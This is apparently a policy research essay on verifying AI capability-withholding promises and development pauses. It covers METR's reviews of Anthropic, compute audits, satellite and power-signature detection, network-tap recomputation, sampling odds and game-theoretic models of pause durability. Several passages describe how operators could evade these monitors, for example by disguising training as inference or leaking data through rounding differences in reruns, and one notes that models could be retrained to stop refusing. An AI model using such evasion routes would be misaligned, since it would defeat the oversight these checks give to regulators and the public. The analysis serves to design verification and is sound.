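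The cuts may have had a modest effect because they came late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing material at that stage would leave whatever Kimi K3 had already learned. A model that gets better at programming in general will probably also get better at writing exploits. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning.

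### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn about a company's internal models and practices. The reviews covered risk and the speed of research, not a promise to withhold a capability, but a verifier of such a promise would need similar access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither. They thought the claim was probably true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public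 report made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Reviewers who have only the company's document can find weak arguments in it, as these did, but can't discover what the company left out of it.

An earlier METR review shows how much outside evidence can matter. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found several faults, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate an important field. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6, the public could not have used it, so the lack of such reports would not have counted as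 evidence.

For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test results, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. A verifier with the same access could say a good deal about the models it was shown, but could not rule out that the company had another model.

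Access to private documents let METR compare them with what Anthropic had told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A verifier who had read only the public version would have had less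 reason to suspect this.

Readers can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details were confidential and could help its competitors make faster progress. That worry is legitimate and would apply equally to a withheld capability, because a detailed account of how a developer built it might help a rival build it too. But a developer could also use a right to redact to hide evidence that it was breaking its promise to withhold the capability.

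METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anyone verifying a withholding commitment should get the same right in writing before starting work. Better still, a regulator could read the unredacted version, so that the public would not have to rely on a single group of reviewers whose access the developer controls.

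## Verifying that a pause is being kept

A developer or state can break a pause inside its own data centers without any outsider using the result. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not have ruled out the existence of a model it was never shown, and a rival state verifying a pause will get less cooperation than METR did. But large-scale AI work needs many specialized chips, which inspectors can count.

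### What the pause forbids

Some pauses forbid training runs above a stated amount of compute. The verifier then has to know how many operations a run used, but not what the model was for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set training limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. Where the limit falls in that range greatly affects what a verifier can detect.

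A pause may instead forbid AI-run research, in which AI agents write code and run experiments to improve the next model. These agents work by inference, the ordinary use of a finished model to produce answers, so their computing looks much like the computing used to serve customers. The verifier needs to know who gave the model its tasks and where the results went. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could have its public models do the research and then sneak the results back in, or use another company's models.

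A pause on deployment forbids putting new models to use. Anyone can see a public launch, but verifying a ban on internal use requires access logs and proof of which model is running, as does verifying that a capability is being withheld.

A lack of new products doesn't confirm any of these pauses. While OpenAI was holding back the finished GPT-4, for example, its product launches couldn't have shown whether it was training a successor. A launch during a pause doesn't prove a breach either, since the developer may have trained the model before the pause began.

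Researchers can also keep finding better methods while training is paused, and developers can then apply them all at once when it resumes. Lifland calls this a "software overhang." Rivals may steal the methods during the pause. A pause that only delays training runs could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability, even if everyone kept it.

### Declaring the chips and their work

Verifying a pause takes five steps. The data center operator declares its chips and sites. The verifier looks for undeclared ones, identifies the kind of work the declared chips are doing, and checks a random sample of that work in detail. It also protects people who report breaches.

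Inspectors could check a declaration of chips with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

A declaration of how a company uses its chips is harder to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the model or data involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Under a slowdown, these shares change to 20% and 51%.

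Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method would work against a company that wanted to cheat. They list using someone else's compute and labeling capability research as something else among the attacks that worry them most. They believe extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that declared 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%.

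Small gaps in an operator's compute records can hide a breach of a strict limit. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, or 72 million chip-hours a month, and its records account for 97% of that time. The missing 2.2 million chip-hours are enough for about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The operator could break a limit of $10^{24}$ within the month, but would need about 27 years of such gaps to reach $10^{27}$. Claims that chips are idle also need checking. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, so a false claim of idleness could hide more than twice as much compute as this gap.

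### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites have unusually large cooling plants for their size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue disappears at smaller sites. The table also shows how long a hidden site of each size would take to reach three possible limits if its chips ran at 40% of their peak.

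| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | How the site looks | Time to $10^{24}$ operations | Time to $10^{25}$ | Time to $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large; difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
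| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site small enough to escape satellite detection is of little concern if the limit is $10^{27}$, but if the limit is $10^{24}$, a building that looks like a hospital from above could be used to break the pause in a month.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, in which software recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study didn't include data centers that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

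Electricity records help find large sites, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. A site with 100 chips draws about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are several million of those.

An advantage of supply records is that they work for sites of any size. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the largest size in the table.

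New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and three firms supply the memory. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Tracking can't recover chips that disappeared before it began, so a verifier would want it running well before anyone agrees to a pause.

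### Telling training from inference

In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses this rhythm to find training that an operator has hidden among declared inference. The test needed only an outside power meter, and over a long run it caught most of the disguised training within a day.

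A sensor on each chip's power supply can react much faster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. A monitor that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

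The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, 100,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips setting off alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. If it leaves out idle time, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss hidden training later without raising any false alarms. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely.

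Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power use would be enough to classify computing work if a state was trying to deceive the verifier. They were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text, which takes up little data, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training, so the groups couldn't efficiently combine for a big run. The verifier wouldn't need to see any of the operator's code.

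None of these methods detects AI-run research, because the agents doing it use inference. A person or an automated system has to read the text to find out what the agents are working on.

### Network taps and recomputation

An operator won't let a rival state read its customers' messages or its research. MIRI's design is meant to let the two sides check the work without exposing either or relying on a single chip that both have to trust. Chips are hard to trust because a manufacturer can sabotage one by changing the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

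The design depends on network taps, devices that copy or intercept the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, explain how such a tap could work, and Cankaya also wrote MIRI's overview. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave a group of AI servers only through monitored cables. The group may be a whole data center or a few hundred chips.
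2. A tap on each cable computes hashes of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A piece of fused glass splits the light carrying them, so the operator gets an identical copy and can check that no secrets are leaving.
3. The operator keeps the original data, with a log that says which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to deliver the matching originals to a sealed facility inside its own data center. If it can't, or if the data don't match the hashes, it has failed the check.
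5. At least three separate sets of computers rerun the selected job. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
6. Software checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model. A short verdict leaves the facility only if all the computers agree on it.

The hashes stop the operator from altering its records once it knows which ones the verifier has picked, as they do in the process proofs for unlearning.

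The verifier may still need to rerun a job on powerful chips that it doesn't trust. MIRI proposes having a small, simple computer send these chips the job's inputs but not the result that the operator declared, so that a sabotaged chip can't return that result without doing the calculation.

The taps can't detect a job that stays inside the servers. An operator might load data under a pretext, secretly train a model on them, and keep it there until the pause ends. Memory wipes, which the verifier can confirm with a proof of secure erasure, would destroy such a model along with everything else on the machines. Afterward, the operator could reload only data that pass through the taps. If a full wipe, including the disks, took a day and the verifier required one weekly, the machines would lose 14% of their time. For comparison, MIRI wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of the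 hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The operator could also smuggle data out through the tap inside ordinary answers. AI chips round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them, so a rerun may differ slightly from the original even if the operator is honest. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making reruns match exactly would prevent this, and MIRI believes that is possible if the operator also logs details such as how many requests each chip processed together.

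Even then, a mismatch might come from a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. The two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because excusing all of them would let cheaters pass off violations as errors, and treating all of them as breaches would soon wreck the agreement. They also need a working tap. Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

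### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the operator's records is false, and the verifier checks $n$ of them at random. If every check of a false record exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
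| 3,000 | Practically certain | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a violation, the verifier has to check about $3/f$ records, whether the operator has a million or a billion, so checking a tiny share of the work can be enough.

The right value of $f$ depends on how much compute would break the pause. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work equals 100 chips running full time, which could perform $10^{24}$ operations in nine and a half months. If that share of the work is falsely recorded, a verifier that checks 3,000 records over the period has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The verifier should sample records in proportion to the compute they used, because otherwise an operator could hide one very large job among millions of small ones.

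The formula overestimates the chance of detection if checks can miss false records. If a check recognizes only half of the false records it examines, the chance of catching at least one in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also doesn't apply to unrecorded work, and checking more records at declared sites won't reveal a secret site.

MIRI argues that a verifier needs to catch a cheater only once, no matter how many times they cheat. A party has no incentive to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain. A 63% chance of being caught may deter a company that would lose its license, but not a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

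### Zero-knowledge proofs and built-in monitors

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret, which would make the sealed facility unnecessary.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. MIRI cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. A company with 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, so it could not prove them all. But MIRI calculates that 100 of those chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for randomly chosen requests. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000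 chips, if the computation needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far.

These proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions. No one has yet worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside a proof, so a proof's result may not exactly match the chip's actual output.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a newer system, FlashProve, and suggests that proofs of inference could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. These proofs would suit a pause on deployment, where the operator must show that it is using only approved models. But like hardware attestation, they cover only participating machines.

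Verifiers could check a large declared training run by rerunning randomly selected parts of it. Proofs of training, like those that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested on tiny models, are much further from practical use.

AI chips could also monitor themselves. Some already have security features that control which software they run and protect it from outside interference, and these features could record the chips' work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this would give the most detailed view of what chips are doing. But it would require the verifier to trust the manufacturer, and operators might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

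A chip could also reveal its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

They saw more promise in a separate security processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded on December 1, 2026 that the technical tools for verifying a pause still weren't ready to deploy.

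### People who could report a breach

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs among the simplest verification methods and the closest to ready, because they don't require new technology. Interviews with staff are nearly as simple. How well either method works depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

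The sampling formula shows roughly how much the number of people matters. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is only 18%. Small sites are therefore harder to find by this method too, since they employ fewer people. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful when a government has selected them for loyalty.

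A reporting channel should lead directly to the verifier, because someone who reports to the operator's own government could be imprisoned. Baker and colleagues suggest that reports should be non-public and limited to breaches of the agreement. This protects trade secrets and gives the operator less reason to oppose the channel. The verifier could also offer to resettle whistleblowers and their families abroad.

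As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may need to know about a breach. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state that controls the weights could also try to train the systems to stop refusing.

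### Where the main reports disagree

| Report | Readiness | What it would cost | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Inspections could start at once; most other methods need years of research | Intrusive access where technology is missing | Classifying work when a state is hiding it |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programs are nearly ready; operators could probably get around today's technical methods | New sensors and trusted computers, and perhaps new chips | Devices that nobody has built or tested |
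| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Rules on data centers not verifiable now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Special hardware in data centers and a shared facility | Proving what a computer did without revealing secrets |
| MIRI (2026) | A draft design, meant to take weeks or months to install | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Physical security, and leaks that bypass the taps |

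MIRI's "weeks or months" is a requirement for the finished system, not a forecast of when engineers will finish it, so it conflicts less with Harack and colleagues' five years than it appears to. The reports broadly agree that verification is possible, but some of them share authors. Scher and Miles Brundage both helped write the Oxford report, and Brundage also helped write the six-layer report. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from four separate inquiries.

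Koopmanschap and Barten also criticize the field as a whole for concentrating mostly on monitoring known chips, when the hardest problem as limits get lower is finding hidden ones. The low-trust design doesn't address how to find hidden chips. Baker and colleagues do, but they limit their report to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

For now, the easiest pause to verify is also the most expensive. Inspectors can confirm that a data center has no power much more easily than they can confirm that it is only serving customers. David (in Somerville) therefore expects that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and sees the new verification tools as a way to turn them back on.

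The next stage might be to allow inference but no training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in this approach but warns against relying on it alone. Developers might be more willing to accept an agreement that allowed some training, but it would be harder to verify, and a verifier that can only check for "no training" could not tell whether they were complying.

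### Research that needs few chips

Critics can object that this monitoring would miss the research that matters. An operator could divide a large training run among many small sites. A few researchers could also find a better algorithm with a modest number of chips or none.

Verifiers can respond to scattered training by tracking chips instead of buildings, limiting the connections between groups of chips, and monitoring smaller sites. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s. This would be a huge task. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is still enough for about 100 H100s. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics chips, which may become useful for scattered training.

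Improvements in algorithms are harder to stop. Lifland favors a cap on all compute for AI research, including small experiments, because researchers usually have to test their ideas. If Dean and Larsen's example company cut its capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, its researchers could run less than a third as many experiments of the same size. They would drop the least promising experiments first, so progress would probably slow by a smaller proportion. The cap would not stop ideas that someone could test on a few undeclared chips.

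A few proposals suggest that governments go further by banning some research or tracking where AI researchers work. These methods would be much more intrusive than counting chips and easy to abuse. A verifier that can't accept them should certify something narrower than a halt to AI development. It could certify, for example, that no declared chip took part in a run above $10^{25}$ operations, and that a hidden site large enough to finish such a run within a month would probably have been found.

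## Estimating how long a pause can hold

A verifier who confirms that everyone is keeping a pause today still doesn't know whether it will last another year. The developer or state that announced the pause may withdraw or rewrite it. Conditions may also change so that one party would do better by cheating or leaving. The record of earlier commitments gives a rough idea of the first risk. For the second, Gan models how the time available to respond to a secret breach shrinks as a pause goes on.

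### Promises kept, revised and dropped

Sixteen companies eventually signed up to the voluntary AI commitments that the White House first secured in July 2023. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well each company's public conduct matched them. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. For the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores rest on what companies disclosed, an outsider can't tell whether a company that scored zero broke the promise or kept it and published nothing about it.

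Anthropic has published enough about its policy to show which promises it tends to keep. It promised stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it activated them in May 2025. It also aimed to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

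Both promises required the company to build something, which gets easier as the work proceeds, whereas a promise to stop usually gets harder to keep every month. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop before it had to act on it.

### The pause clause that lasted 29 months

Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). It removed this commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation.

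Yet according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the situation the company feared, in which careless rivals overtake a developer that pauses alone, "has not yet arisen". The clause had therefore lasted 29 months without forcing Anthropic to fall behind anyone, so its survival is poor evidence of how it would have fared under pressure.

Anthropic (2026) also gave the more technical reason that nobody could tell when the clause applied. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory trials finished, stronger models were available. A conditional pause can fail this way by never starting, even if nobody breaks its terms.

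An earlier revision, in May 2025, narrowed the security standard that accompanied Anthropic's stronger safeguards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing was convenient, since Anthropic activated those safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it had in mind didn't depend on theft. It may have been right, but a verifier should expect revisions when a promise is about to become hard to keep.

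According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. For estimating permanence, the procedure for changing the policy matters more than who is right. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could withdraw any promise in the policy without advance notice.

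Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. At that rate, a one-year pause would go through about three revisions. If we treat one removal in 29 months as a constant risk, a similar clause has a 66% chance of lasting one year and a 44% chance of lasting two. A single case is a weak basis for an estimate, and I expect a clause that was actually halting training would face more pressure than this one did. A law or a large penalty for withdrawal would make the clause more likely to last.

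### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some commitments specify conditions under which the developer may relax them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its promises to delay depend on the state of the competition. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

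| State of the competition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are as good as theirs |
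| A close competitor with weak protections, or too little evidence to tell | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic's promise does not cover a close race with a careless rival, when a developer would be under the most pressure to abandon a pause. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

To estimate how long such a promise will last, a verifier has to predict what every competitor will do. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90% chance of keeping strong protections for a year. If they act independently, the chance that all five will do so is 59%.

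Countries may reason the same way. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. He argued that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

### Calls for a slowdown and commitments to one

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The government could agree to this without any company having to slow down.

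Amodei's September essay called more directly for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them specified a speed or a starting date in their endorsements.

Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), but neither company has to slow down as a result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology wants evaluation to come with mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibility (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

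On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlined legislation to slow development. It would include a waiting period before a developer can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic is starting with 14, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable.

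Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate us from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could still be used for the research during each wait.

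Anthropic also announced a six-week delay, but news reports differ on what it is delaying. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Parekh describe Anthropic as delaying training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as delaying release and limiting employees' use of the model. Anthropic may be doing all three, but a verifier would need chip records to check the delay in training and access logs to check the limits on employees' use.

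| Statement in 2026 | Who would slow down | By how much | Does it commit anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Leading developers | Not stated | No |
| Executives' endorsements, September | Leading developers | Not stated | Only to admitting evaluators |
| Proposed law, November | Leading developers | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Anthropic | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Yes, "as an experiment" |
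| Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks, once | Yes; it may extend the delay in January |

The two real commitments are outside Anthropic's formal policy. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of that policy as current. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but an experiment can also end.

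### Whether the rules would serve the incumbents

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

This objection is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a large company relatively little but could be a serious burden for a small one. A waiting period mainly delays whoever has just trained the best model, so it should help challengers catch up.

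Anthropic has now partly met Sacks's challenge, though at little cost. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or that the proposed law would help the company, and we can't tell which from the share price. Suspicion that a law favors one company could itself shorten how long the law lasts, because companies that think it was written to hurt them will lobby to repeal it.

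### Why the time to respond shrinks

Now suppose that two rival countries have agreed to pause and that neither wants to change the terms. Gan shows how the agreement can become harder to sustain anyway. The model works as follows:

1. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making their models more capable. The gap between them stays fixed.
2. Both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.
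3. The follower secretly resumes development. The later it does so, the more compute it has, and the sooner it reaches the level at which the leader stopped.
4. The leader has to discover the breach and restart before then. Its response window is the follower's catch-up time, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, while one that waits until month 24 needs only 5.74 months. Suppose the parties judged at the outset that discovering a breach within ten months would be soon enough. That would be too slow for a breach in month 12, because the follower would catch up after 8.61 months.

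### What monitoring both sides would accept

Gan then asks when two governments would keep such an agreement, which depends on how much they value each outcome. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it ends its own pause and both are racing again.

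Let $m$ be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a breach, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance that a breach escapes notice throughout the window is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$e^{-mw}(3.2 - 1.0) \le 2.5 - 1.0$$

which requires $mw$ to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. Both conditions hold only if

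$$\frac{0.383}{w} \le m \le \frac{1.5}{27} \approx 0.056$$

so the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed ($m$) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race.

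At the start, the monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32% chance of exposing a breach in time, so a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed. This chance is enough to deter cheating because a country that is caught loses so much. Raising it to 95% would require about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times the most that either country would pay for.

Whistleblowers could supply much of this monitoring. Fifty people who each have a 2% chance a year of reporting a secret project would produce about 0.084 findings a month, which is enough even at month 24. Ten such people would produce about 0.017 a month, which is too little even on the first day.

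Gan considers two ways to make the agreement last longer. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8. The agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8, because a cheater could no longer catch up before everyone restarts at the planned end of the pause in month 36.

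### How far the date depends on the inputs

Gan calls these dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the figures for compute growth, monitoring cost and the value of each outcome. The outcome values depend partly on how much survival and strategic control are worth to a country, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide either figure.

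| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI takes 36 months at full speed, not 18, to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts | 19.1 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
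| Follower owes 61% of its initial progress to the leader's ideas, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

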